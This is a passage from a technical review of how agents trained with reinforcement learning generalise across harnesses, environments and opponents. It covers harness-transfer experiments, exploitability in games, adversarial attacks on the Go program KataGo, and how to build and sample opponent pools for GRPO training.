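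Yu and colleagues did run a controlled comparison. They trained two agents from the same starting model, on the same tasks and with the same recipe. One practised only in ZeroClaw, and the other in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex, during both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of ClawEval tasks solved on a single attempt:

| Harnesses in training | Tested in ZeroClaw | Tested in OpenClaw | Tested in Codex |
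|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

The middle row shows that training in ZeroClaw alone raised the agent's score in Codex, which it had never used, from 12.2 to 16.8. Some of what it learned was therefore about the tasks rather than ZeroClaw. The gain in Codex was 4.6 points, compared with 13.5 in ZeroClaw.

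The second agent had practised in all three harnesses, including Codex, so the 32.5 in the bottom row measures the benefit of training in the test harness, not a larger transfer effect. The comparison shows that a developer who knows the agent will run in Codex should train it there. It doesn't show whether practice in several harnesses prepares an agent for one it has never seen. Training in ZeroClaw and OpenClaw and then testing in Codex would have addressed that directly, as would a larger set of held-out harnesses like the 18 that Bai and colleagues used.

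It is also slightly unclear which harnesses the second agent used. Its three scores are identical to those of the main model Yu and colleagues describe elsewhere in the paper, and that model also trained in the ReAct loop. The comparison may therefore be between one harness and four.

Similarity between harnesses is a poor, or at least ambiguous, guide to transfer in these results. Training in ZeroClaw, a cut-down version of OpenClaw, raised scores less in OpenClaw than in Codex (3.3 points against 4.6). But as a share of the gain from training in the target harness as well, the improvement was larger in OpenClaw (35% against 23%). With only two unseen harnesses, it is hard to say which comparison is more informative.

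A change of harness can also raise a score. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant from the same starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, on about 200 synthetic tasks. The assistant solved 59.6% of ClawEval tasks in at least one of three attempts when run in a ReAct-style harness, and 73.9% when run in ZeroClaw with the same weights. The share of tasks it solved in all three attempts rose from 31.7% to 41.0%.

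The trained model evidently kept its skills in the new harness, but part of the increase probably did not come from training. Yu and colleagues found that the untrained model also scored higher in ZeroClaw (44.7%) than in ReAct (39.8%) on the same three-attempt measure. If the same difference applies to the trained model, about 5 of the 14 points reflect an easier harness. A lower score in OpenClaw or Codex may likewise reflect a harder harness rather than overfitting.

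Peng and colleagues also varied the harness when training their coding agent. They collected 107,000 recordings of two stronger models working in OpenHands and mini-swe-agent. A version built on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking solved 64.3% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified after supervised fine-tuning and 67.5% after reinforcement learning. Both figures come from mini-swe-agent, so they too measure performance in a harness used in training.

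Developers of general-purpose models have started to examine this too. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek-AI evaluates its model across several agent scaffolds (harnesses) in addition to its main benchmarks. The training recipe follows established practice, and the company says the substantive changes are in its data pipeline, which synthesises tasks and environments on a large scale. Tests across scaffolds show how much a finished model's performance varies between them. A developer would also have to train a version without varied training to find out what that variety contributed, as Yu and colleagues did.

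### Learning the task under every variant

Training on varied prompts or harnesses might give an agent too little practice with each one. Aissi and colleagues' agents lost a little of their peak performance when they trained on four prompt formulations instead of one. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, however, an agent trained only in the ZeroClaw harness scored 46.0 there, while one trained in several harnesses scored 48.5. The second agent presumably had far fewer rollouts in ZeroClaw, because the researchers assigned each task to one harness. They attribute its higher score to the wider range of tool calls and control flows it encountered. A difference of 2.5 points with no reported margin of error is slim evidence of a benefit, but it suggests that any loss in performance was small.

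Some harnesses are harder to learn in than others. After supervised fine-tuning, the agent still failed all three attempts at 76% of ClawEval tasks under OpenClaw, compared with 65% under Codex and 34% under ZeroClaw. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail with the same reward. The training tasks were different from the ClawEval tasks, but if the failure pattern was similar, many OpenClaw groups would have provided no signal.

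Difficulty does not fully explain the gains, however. Reinforcement learning added 11.4 points under Codex and only 4.2 under OpenClaw, although repeated failure was common under both. Yu and colleagues point out that OpenClaw uses far longer prompts and contexts than the other harnesses.

How a developer mixes harnesses also affects the training signal. Suppose a group has four attempts in an easy harness, of which three succeed, and four in a hard harness, of which one succeeds. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The advantages in the hard harness add up to −2, so training on balance discourages what the agent did there, even if it played as well as the harness allowed.

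If the four attempts in the hard harness form their own group, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The one success now has an advantage of +1.73, and each failure has −0.58. The four advantages sum to zero, and the rare success gets more weight. Yu and colleagues assigned each task to a single harness, so the attempts they compared with each other all used the same harness.

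Large harnesses cause a different problem for GRPO. They may compress the history partway through a session or hand part of the work to a second copy of the model, so one attempt becomes several training samples with different beginnings and the same final outcome. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* says this makes a consistent group average hard to define. It therefore uses PPO and gives PPO's second model, which predicts reward, information that the agent cannot see, such as the test results and later steps. Yu and colleagues keep GRPO and average the samples within each attempt before comparing attempts.

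Software faults can also corrupt the learning signal. In early training runs, about 16% of the attempts that the KAT-Coder team checked contained at least one failure of the test environment. Some of these failures caused the agent's work to be graded incorrectly, which in effect reversed the reward. The team had blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. After they repaired the environment, the error rate fell below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often. Faults that developers add on purpose do not corrupt the signal in this way, because the tests still grade the finished program correctly.

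Converting between text and tokens can also cause errors. A harness normally exchanges text with the model, and converting that text back into tokens can split words differently from how the model wrote them. Training would then adjust the probabilities of tokens that the model never produced. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* reports such mismatches in about 40% of samples in tasks of around 200 turns. The developers avoid them by placing a server between the model and the harness to handle the model's original tokens. The server also lets them connect any harness without exposing its internal workings to the training software. Yu and colleagues' system uses a similar intermediary, which records each prompt and response as the harness runs.

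### One general policy or many special ones

An agent could score perfectly on all K variants by learning a separate method for each. The argument for randomisation depends on one general method being easier to learn, and on training finding the easier solution. Neither is guaranteed, and the separate representations in Aissi and colleagues' agents are compatible with the agents having learned four separate methods.

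As K grows, the balance should shift towards reading the prompt, because each new variant adds something to memorise, while an agent that reads the tool's name in its prompt has nothing more to learn. This makes random renaming a stronger form of variation than a short list of alternatives. The KAT-Coder team can generate practically unlimited tool names, but only a few tool-calling protocols are in common use, and a capable model could memorise them all. Memorising them may be good enough if the deployed harness uses one of them, but it would not help with an unfamiliar protocol.

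The results from Yu and colleagues suggest that agents learn a mixture of general skills and knowledge specific to a harness. The second agent gained 20.3 points in Codex, while the first gained 4.6 without practising there. Much of the difference may be knowledge specific to Codex. But practice in other harnesses did not hurt performance in ZeroClaw and may have improved it, which would be surprising if the agent were learning entirely separate skills. Wei and colleagues' gain on unseen prompts is better evidence of a general method, though it concerns wording and not whole harnesses.

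A developer can also reward consistency directly. In *CPC-GRPO*, Kim and Kang describe a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't need known correct answers. The model writes candidate responses to several paraphrases of a question, and the software computes the probability the model assigns to each response under the other paraphrases. Responses that are probable across the paraphrases earn a higher reward, so those that depend on one phrasing earn less.

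This rewards consistency directly, whereas ordinary randomisation relies on it emerging during training. The drawback is that the reward could reinforce mistakes, because a model that makes the same confident mistake under every paraphrase would have high agreement. For a task with a reliable score, such as a coding task with tests or a negotiation with known price limits, it would make more sense to add agreement to that score than to replace it.

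### Irrelevant details in the environment

A developer can also vary the observations that the environment sends back. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, studied what happens to a language-model agent's other abilities when reinforcement learning concentrates on one environment. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four text environments:

- WebShop, where the agent looks for a product that matches a request.
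- ALFWorld, where it does household tasks.
- SciWorld, where it carries out procedures in a laboratory.
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck.

They trained agents in one environment at a time and tested them in the others, with three random seeds per condition. Moving to another environment is a much larger change than a new prompt or harness because the task itself is different. Training usually made the agent worse in the other environments. Agents trained in ALFWorld, which has the shortest observations (1,572 characters on average, against 3,114 in Sokoban), did poorly elsewhere, while those trained in Sokoban did fairly well. The realism of the environment did not explain the differences. The researchers acknowledge that four environments are too few to establish a cause, so they followed up with an intervention.

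Their method adds a short piece of irrelevant text to what the agent reads. In a household task, this might be a remark that the wall is blue, or a description of a monitor showing a page from an online shop. The environment and the reward still use the original state, so the right action stays the same. The researchers added text to a randomly chosen half of the attempts. Too little text had no noticeable effect, and too much made the tasks hard to learn. They suggest increasing the amount until performance in the training environment drops.

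The experiment used two starting models, one of which had a supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning. The table gives the average success rate in environments not used for training, calculated from the paper's individual results. The averages for the model without a warm-up exclude SciWorld, where it almost never succeeded.

| Starting model and training environment | Before this training | After training on plain observations | After training with irrelevant details |
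|---|---|---|---|
| No warm-up, ALFWorld | 23.5 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| No warm-up, WebShop | 19.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 |
| No warm-up, Sokoban | 30.1 | 17.8 | 23.0 |
| Warm-up, ALFWorld | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| Warm-up, WebShop | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| Warm-up, Sokoban | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |

The irrelevant details helped in all six cases. Without a warm-up, the paper's success rates give relative improvements of 20%, 22% and 30%, although the paper itself reports 33% to 43%. With a warm-up, the improvements were 7%, 33% and 6%. In all six cases, the agent still did worse in the other environments than before this training began.

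The effect varied within those averages. The agents that trained in ALFWorld and WebShop without a warm-up did slightly worse in Sokoban when the details were present, so their whole average improvement came from the other test environment. One suggested addition for ALFWorld is a random WebShop page, which would make WebShop a weaker test of transfer for an agent that had read such pages.

The added text had little consistent effect on learning in the training environment, where the change in the gain ranged from a loss of 4 points to an improvement of 4. The details are therefore unlikely to have protected other abilities merely by slowing the agent's learning. Liu and colleagues think the agent learns to pick out relevant information from longer text and depends less on patterns specific to one environment. If so, the second premise needs some loosening. The training variants helped even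 though they did not literally cover the test conditions, since nothing in a web shop resembles the blue wall.

Reasoning step by step before acting usually mattered more. The warmed-up agent that trained in ALFWorld succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks if it reasoned first, and in 1.0% if it had learned to act without reasoning. In ALFWorld itself, reasoning could slightly lower the score. Without a warm-up, the agent scored 73.0% with reasoning and 77.0% without it. The easiest policy to learn in a single environment may well be a set of shallow responses that are useless once the environment changes.

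The supervised warm-up protected performance in the environments it covered but worsened forgetting in Sokoban, which it did not cover. Its data combined expert demonstrations from SciWorld with the model's own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop, including failed ones. After reinforcement learning in Sokoban, success in WebShop fell from 34.4% to 15.0% without the warm-up, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. After reinforcement learning in WebShop, the Sokoban score barely changed without the warm-up (12.5% to 12.8%) but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with it. Liu and colleagues advise developers who do not know where an agent will work to limit the warm-up and make its data as broad as possible.

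## Overfitting to one opponent

If only the prompt and harness vary, a haggling or game-playing agent still faces the same opponent in every rollout. A new opponent can change which strategy earns the most reward, so opponents cannot be treated as nuisance variation, and game theory offers better tools for handling them.

### Best response and exploitability

When the prompt p is fixed, we write J(π; p, o) as J(π; o). The best response to an opponent o is the policy with the highest J(π; o), and the best response to a mixture of opponents is the policy with the highest average J(π; o) over the mixture.

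Exploitability is how much a policy can lose to the opponent best suited to beat it. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss,

exploitability(π) = v − the lowest J(π; o) over all possible opponents o

Here v is the value of the game, the average reward that a perfect player can guarantee against any opponent. It is zero when the rules are the same for both players. A policy with an exploitability of zero is an equilibrium strategy.

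Training against a single opponent o₀ raises J(π; o₀) and pushes the agent towards the best response to o₀. Exploitability, however, depends on the opponent against which the agent does worst. If that opponent never appears in a rollout, no reward reflects it, and the agent can become more exploitable while its training score improves. Haggling is not zero-sum, because both sides get nothing if either walks away, but a developer can still ask how the agent would do against its worst-case opponent. Games with cooperative partners need different measures.

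Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of how a strategy can do well against one opponent and badly against another. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Opponent A plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Opponent B plays scissors half the time and the other two a quarter each. Always playing paper against A wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 per game. Against B, it wins a quarter and loses half, for an average of −0.25.

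| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against an equal mix of A and B | Against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | −1 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −0.25 | 0 | −0.125 | −1 |
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that plays paper with probability q, and otherwise picks one of the three moves at random, earns an average of q/4 points per game against A and loses an average of q to a player who always chooses scissors. Training against A rewards only the first payoff, so it drives q to 1. The agent then gains a quarter of a point per game against A, but its exploitability rises from 0 to 1, the maximum.

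Training against both A and B changes the best fixed move to rock, which is just as exploitable. Uniformly random play cannot be exploited, but it gains nothing from either opponent's predictable habits.

An agent that can tell from earlier rounds which opponent it faces can do better than any fixed move, playing paper against A and rock against B for 0.25 a game against each. Rock is twice as likely from A as from B, and scissors are twice as likely from B as from A. The best plan is to open with rock and switch to paper once the opponent has played at least two more rocks than scissors. An agent following this plan loses every round to a third player who always plays paper, because paper is equally likely from A and B and so the agent never switches from rock. Its exploitability is therefore still 1, even though it has adapted perfectly to the two opponents in its pool.

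### Language models trained against fixed opponents

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, compared self-play with training against a fixed opponent, using Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. For both tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, a three-card form of poker, they trained one agent against itself and another against a fixed expert. The tic-tac-toe expert was a search program that ran 100 simulations, and the poker expert followed an equilibrium strategy.

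The researchers tested each agent on six games, five of them new to it. Connect Four and Leduc hold'em are larger games similar to tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, respectively. In the two versions of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, the agent plays with a copy of itself. On the scale below, 0 is the worst result observed and 100 the best possible in theory. For the competitive games, the figures average the paper's scores for moving first and moving second.

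| Training | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Mini Hanabi | Connect Four | Leduc hold'em | Simple Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, self-play | 53.7 | 38.8 | 50.5 | 22.8 | 43.0 | 29.8 |
| Tic-tac-toe, fixed expert | 65.0 | 46.0 | 34.9 | 13.0 | 41.5 | 12.2 |
| Kuhn poker, self-play | 47.7 | 50.8 | 45.0 | 20.2 | 63.0 | 29.4 |
| Kuhn poker, fixed expert | 0 | 45.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the agents trained against fixed experts overfitted. The results for the two agents trained on tic-tac-toe partly fit this description. The agent trained against the expert scored higher than its self-play counterpart in tic-tac-toe and much lower in Connect Four and both versions of Hanabi, but it did better in Kuhn poker and nearly as well in Leduc hold'em. Its training opponent was also one of the two search programs in the tic-tac-toe test, so familiarity may explain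 some of its lead in that game.

All the losses in this experiment come from changing the game, so the comparison does not isolate overfitting to the opponent. It better supports the broader claim that training against a fixed opponent can narrow what an agent learns.

The poker results need a different explanation. The agent trained against the expert did slightly worse than the self-play agent even in Kuhn poker, where the test opponent was the same expert. It scored zero in the other five games. Yuan and colleagues call this "strategic mode collapse", but zeros in such different games would also fit a more basic failure, such as the agent no longer writing legal moves.

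An equilibrium player is also a poor training opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, it chooses moves uniformly at random, so every policy earns zero on average against it and the reward gives an agent no reason to prefer one move to another. Kuhn poker is less extreme, because some mistakes do lose chips against an equilibrium player. But a first player holding the lowest card earns the same on average against it by always bluffing as by never bluffing. Another opponent could punish constant bluffing by calling more often, but the equilibrium player never changes its play. Testing against the same player also fails to penalise such bluffing, so the poker scores don't measure how exploitable either agent is.

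In *GIFT*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to play tic-tac-toe, one against Gemini-2.5-Flash and the other against Qwen3-14B, and tested both in 100 games against Gemini-2.5-Flash. The version trained against Qwen3-14B won 75% of its games and the version trained against Gemini won 46%, compared with 1% for the untrained model. A simple account of overfitting predicts that the version trained against Gemini would do better, because it was tested against the same opponent.

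Qwen3-14B was the stronger tic-tac-toe player, with a 66% success rate against Gemini in direct play. Lyu and colleagues suggest that training against it forced the agent to learn more robust strategies. The choice of opponent mattered far less in Who's the Spy, a word game about spotting the player with a different secret word. The agent trained against Gemini won 38% of games and the one trained against Qwen won 33%, a difference that chance could easily produce in 100 games.

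The researchers describe the effect on general benchmarks as relatively small. This is fair for Who's the Spy, where the average over four benchmarks was 36.12 with Gemini as the training opponent and 35.27 with Qwen. The averages differed more after tic-tac-toe training, at 29.57 with Gemini and 35.00 with Qwen, and scores on questions about social situations differed by 13 points. These differences are much smaller than the 29-point difference in tic-tac-toe itself, but they are not negligible.

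### Overfitting or too little to learn from

An agent can do badly against new opponents because it has specialised in its training opponent, or because it learned little from playing that opponent. A specialised agent should still do well against its training opponent, while an agent that learned little should do badly against every opponent. The tic-tac-toe agent in *MARSHAL* shows some signs of specialisation. The poker agent and the agent that *GIFT* trained against Gemini do not, since each did worse against its own training opponent than an agent trained in another way.

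*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found the same pattern in a card game, using game-playing networks rather than language models. Agents trained by self-play did better than those trained only against a fixed hand-written strategy, even when tested against that strategy. The paper attributes this to self-play providing weak opponents at first and stronger ones as the agent improves.

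Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, studied what a model learns from opponents of different strengths. A 7-billion-parameter model played each of six games, including Connect Four and Liar's Dice, 1,000 times per condition. Its opponents were a random player, a copy of itself, and a search program at six levels of strength. The untrained model won 57% of games against the random player and between 5% and 35% against the search program.

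The researchers used these recordings to estimate the value of each action as the share of games the model won after taking it in that position. They first trained the model to imitate actions that won more than half the time, then to prefer those actions to the others. Self-play gave the best results against four test opponents: a random player, the strongest search program, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

When the players were badly matched, the stronger one kept winning in the same few ways, so the recordings contained fewer distinct actions. Strong opponents also left the model with few winning actions to imitate. Repeating the data from games against the weakest search program until there was as much as in self-play made the trained model worse. Matching the numbers of good and bad actions as well lowered the win rate by another 3%. The problem was apparently a lack of variety, which repeating the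 data could not fix. A fixed opponent that is far too strong or too weak may therefore produce a poor agent without any overfitting in the strict sense.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that self-play beat training against fixed Mistral and Gemini models, and they argue that a fixed opponent leads an agent to exploit static strategies. The result is consistent with that explanation, but a mismatch in strength between the agent and the fixed models could also explain it. The clearest sign of specialisation in recent language models comes from *GPT-Red* (2026), where models trained against one fixed opponent did well against it but worse against held-out opponents.

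### When self-play overfits

Self-play removes the fixed opponent, but the agent still meets only players like itself. *Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) describes a case where this went wrong, with small neural networks rather than language models. Two players move around a grid of 100 tiles, painting each tile they step on, and can lock a tile so that the other cannot take it back. The player with more tiles after 250 steps wins. The players were separate networks that learned alongside each other, which Singh treats as a form of self-play.

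After Singh had fixed several faults in the training program, one of the networks won 73.5% of its games against a random player at episode 8,000, but only 21.6% at episode 12,000. That is far below the 50% that a random player would win against another. The network's win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout. Any two evenly matched players produce that figure in a symmetric game, whether both are good or both are bad, so the usual training graph did not show the decline.

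Singh attributes the collapse to the two networks specialising in countering each other and forgetting how to play against other opponents. This is plausible, but both could also have become worse at the game in general. A match between the network at episode 12,000 and its own snapshot from episode 8,000 would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Singh does not report one. The evidence for the collapse also comes from a single training run.

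The remedy was to replace the training partner with a random player in 20% of episodes. Over ten runs with different random seeds, the win rate against a random player at episode 12,000 averaged 77.1% and ranged from 55.7% to 93.9%. None of these runs collapsed as the original run had.

The test opponent was the same random player that Singh had added to training, so these results are little evidence of how well the network would play against new opponents. Adding random opponents was also not enough by itself. In another run, Singh kept them but stopped rescaling the network's inputs to a common range. By episode 8,400 the network had won 97% to 100% of recent games against its training partner, but at the end it won only 12.6% against a random player, even though it had faced one in a fifth of its training. Specialisation in the training partner explains at most part of that result.

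*Alpha-Kitten* (2026), which studies another card game, gives better evidence of how agents perform against opponents from outside their training system. It compares training recipes that combine self-play with fixed opponents in different proportions. The recipe that kept returning to fixed opponents ranked first against all four outside players, two of which were language models, but near the bottom in a playoff among the trained agents. Such a playoff can mislead a developer in much the same way as Singh's training graph, because every player comes from the same training system.

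### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go programs are far stronger than Singh's networks, but self-play still left them with a serious weakness. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and remove any group of the opponent's stones that they completely surround. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, combines a neural network (not a language model) with a search through possible continuations. It learned by self-play and plays well above the level of human professionals.

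Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, set out to find an opponent that could beat it:

1. They froze a copy of KataGo, so that it could not learn.
2. They trained a new network, the adversary, in games against this copy, using only the adversary's moves as training data.
3. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
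4. The adversary began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold.

This procedure searches for an approximate best response to KataGo. A true best response would do at least as well, so the adversary's success gives a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability.

The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented these early passes and trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

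The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo using 4,096 search steps per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat any human. If an adversary win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and an even match as 0, KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.95. More search helped only somewhat. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

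The adversary beats the Go program KataGo, and KataGo beats human professionals, but even amateurs beat the adversary, so the results form a cycle as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that does well against strong opponents can therefore still do very badly against a weak but unfamiliar one.

The adversary was itself highly specialised to its opponent. It won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had not trained against. The underlying weakness was more general, though. One member of the team, an expert Go player, learned the ring attack from game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other people have since used it to beat several other leading programs.

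### Attempts to train the weakness away

In response, KataGo's developers began training it against the attack in December 2022, starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new version that used only 32 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended program, and it won 47% of games against a version using 4,096 steps. It still won by capturing rings, but the rings were built slightly differently.

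Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first continued KataGo's own training on games from chosen positions, whose share had grown to a few tenths of a percent. The second alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The third was a new program built around a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design.

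The table shows how newly trained adversaries fared against the defended programs. The gift attack induces KataGo to give away two stones when a rule against repeating positions prevents it from recapturing. It does not involve a ring.

| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move by the defended program | Games the attack won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
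| Chosen positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Chosen positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| New network design | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

After the nine-round defence, the final program usually beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds when given a moderate amount of search. The defence also made new attacks harder, as the 4% in the table indicates. However, the separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the defended program's training compute to win 81% of games at the lower search setting. Every adversary in the series attacked a ring, though the rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. Human players find these variations similar and about equally easy to defend against,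 but the program's defence against one did not reliably work against the next.

The result for the new network design makes KataGo's original architecture an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause. They suggest that an agent whose only opponent matches it in strength and reasoning may explore too little, and so may settle on a way of judging groups of stones that fails on rings. They did not train a comparable program without self-play, so this is a conjecture.

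The Go results suggest that adding an opponent to the training pool mostly protects against that opponent and close copies of it. Small changes within the same family of attacks defeated a defence trained on nine examples. Even good results against the training pool are therefore weak evidence that an agent can withstand an opponent that deliberately looks for its weaknesses.

Most new opponents are unlike these adversaries, which trained for a long time against a frozen program whose network they could query freely. An ordinary customer haggling with an agent meets it once or twice. The agent's average return over deployment could therefore be high even if its exploitability is close to the maximum. The difference between average return and exploitability matters less once people share what works, as Go players did with the ring attack, because a rare kind of opponent can quickly become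 common.

Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, because defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing. Finding new attacks takes more, and in their nine-round experiment it took 18 times as much computing as the defence. They also point to methods that train a whole population of players, such as leagues, which could discover attacks like the ring without anyone designing them.

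## Building and sampling an opponent pool

A developer training an agent against a pool of opponents has to decide which opponents to include, how often the agent plays each one, and how to compare results from games against different opponents. Game theorists studied how to choose and weight opponents decades before anyone trained a language model.

### From fictitious play to leagues

In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, two players play the same game repeatedly. In each round, each player counts how often the other has used each move so far and plays the best response to those frequencies. The opponent pool is the other player's whole history, with every past round weighted equally. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the frequencies converge to an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves.

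Robinson's result applies only to the frequencies of the players' past moves. In rock-paper-scissors, these approach a third each, but the players never stop switching from one predictable move to another. A player must pick at random from its history to benefit, so a developer who trains this way and deploys only the final snapshot loses the guarantee. In games that are not zero-sum, the frequencies may never settle.

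Fictitious play also needs an exact best response in every round, which nobody can compute for a game like Go. Policy-space response oracles, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues described in 2017, replace single moves with whole policies and use reinforcement learning to approximate the best response:

1. Every policy in the pool plays every other, and the average results go into a table.
2. A solver treats the table as a small game in which a "move" is the choice of a policy. It computes a mixture over the pool, such as the equilibrium of that small game.
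3. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy against opponents from this mixture.
4. The new policy joins the pool, and the cycle repeats.

The table makes it possible to weight opponents by how much they matter. A policy that the others beat easily can get a weight of zero. The procedure works much like fictitious play when the weights are equal, and becomes a simple form of self-play when the newest policy gets all the weight.

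In a finite two-player zero-sum game, with exact best responses and an equilibrium mixture, this procedure reaches an equilibrium of the full game, although the pool may first have to grow until it contains every pure strategy. Reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, so the guarantee does not hold in practice. If training fails to produce a policy that beats the mixture, the search may have been too weak, just as KataGo looked unbeatable until someone trained an adversary that beat it.

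AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that DeepMind published in 2019, added opponents trained only to expose weaknesses. Its players were neural networks but not language models, and they first learned from recordings of human games. The main agents in its league are meant to become strong in general. Main exploiters train only against the main agents, while league exploiters train against the whole league, and frozen copies of all three types remain as opponents. An exploiter doesn't have to play well against anyone else, so it can pursue a narrow trick that an all-round player would never settle on. AlphaStar reached grandmaster level, the top rank on the public server, but there is no proof that its league training converges.

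### Prioritised sampling

A league soon contains far more opponents than an agent can usefully practise against, and many of them are old and weak. AlphaStar chose among them by win rate, a method called prioritised fictitious self-play. One of its formulas, which *Alpha-Kitten* also uses, gives an opponent the weight

w = x(1 − x)

where x is the agent's recent win rate against that opponent. At x = 0.5 the weight is 0.25, and at x = 0.9 it is 0.09. In a pool with just one opponent of each kind, the agent would play the evenly matched one in 0.25 ÷ 0.34, or 74%, of its games. An opponent that always wins or always loses gets a weight of zero.

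The formula is the variance of a single win-or-loss result, which is highest when each side is equally likely to win. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of games with identical results. An agent that wins 90% of the time will win all eight games in a group about 43% of the time, while at a win rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups have identical results. AlphaStar's default formula instead favoured the opponents that beat the agent most often. This gives the agent more practice where it struggles, but it can leave a weak agent playing games it has almost no chance of winning.

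A strict x(1 − x) rule would also stop the agent from meeting opponents it has learned to beat, and it might then forget how to beat them. *Alpha-Kitten* guards against this by setting a minimum weight of 0.01 and ignoring the weights in 30% of draws. It calculates x from the last 50 games and gives the maximum weight, 0.25, to any opponent the agent has not yet met.

Prioritised sampling can only produce even matches if the pool contains opponents about as strong as the agent. In the five runs that used GRPO in the league, the agents were still winning between 66% and 82% of their games at the end of training. Many of their opponents were weaker, including older copies of themselves. The agents also always moved first in training, which is an advantage in this game. When the finished agents played one another, the first player won 63.4% of the time.

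### One opponent per group

Mixing opponents within a GRPO group distorts the advantages in the same way as mixing easy and hard harnesses. Suppose an agent has a sound opening and a reckless one. A weak opponent loses to both. A strong opponent always beats the reckless opening and loses to the sound one half the time. Here are two possible groups of four games, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss:

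| Group | Opponent | Opening | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed opponents | Weak | Reckless | 1 | +0.58 |
| | Weak | Reckless | 1 | +0.58 |
| | Strong | Sound | 1 | +0.58 |
| | Strong | Sound | 0 | −1.73 |
| One opponent | Strong | Reckless | 0 | −0.58 |
| | Strong | Reckless | 0 | −0.58 |
| | Strong | Sound | 1 | +1.73 |
| | Strong | Sound | 0 | −0.58 |

In the mixed group, the advantages add up to +1.15 for the reckless opening and −1.15 for the sound one, so training favours the reckless one. The reckless opening got the credit because the agent happened to draw an easy opponent. When all four games are against the strong opponent, the totals are reversed.

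The opponent is drawn independently of the opening the agent picks, so the luck of the draw roughly evens out over many groups. Mixing opponents therefore mainly makes the training signal noisier. Averaging out that noise takes more games, each of which requires many calls to a language model. Holding the opponent fixed removes this source of noise without extra computation.

*Alpha-Kitten* holds each opponent fixed for 64 games and makes one GRPO update from them. A win against an opponent that the agent beats 90% of the time then has an advantage of only +0.33, while a loss has −3. The program plays eight of these 64-game blocks at a time with the same weights, then makes a separate update from each block in turn.

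Luck with the cards also adds noise. In their poker training, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026, *From Player to Master*) remove this luck by giving every attempt in a group the same cards and the same opponent, so differences in reward come mostly from the model's actions.

### Fixed opponents and snapshots in *Alpha-Kitten*

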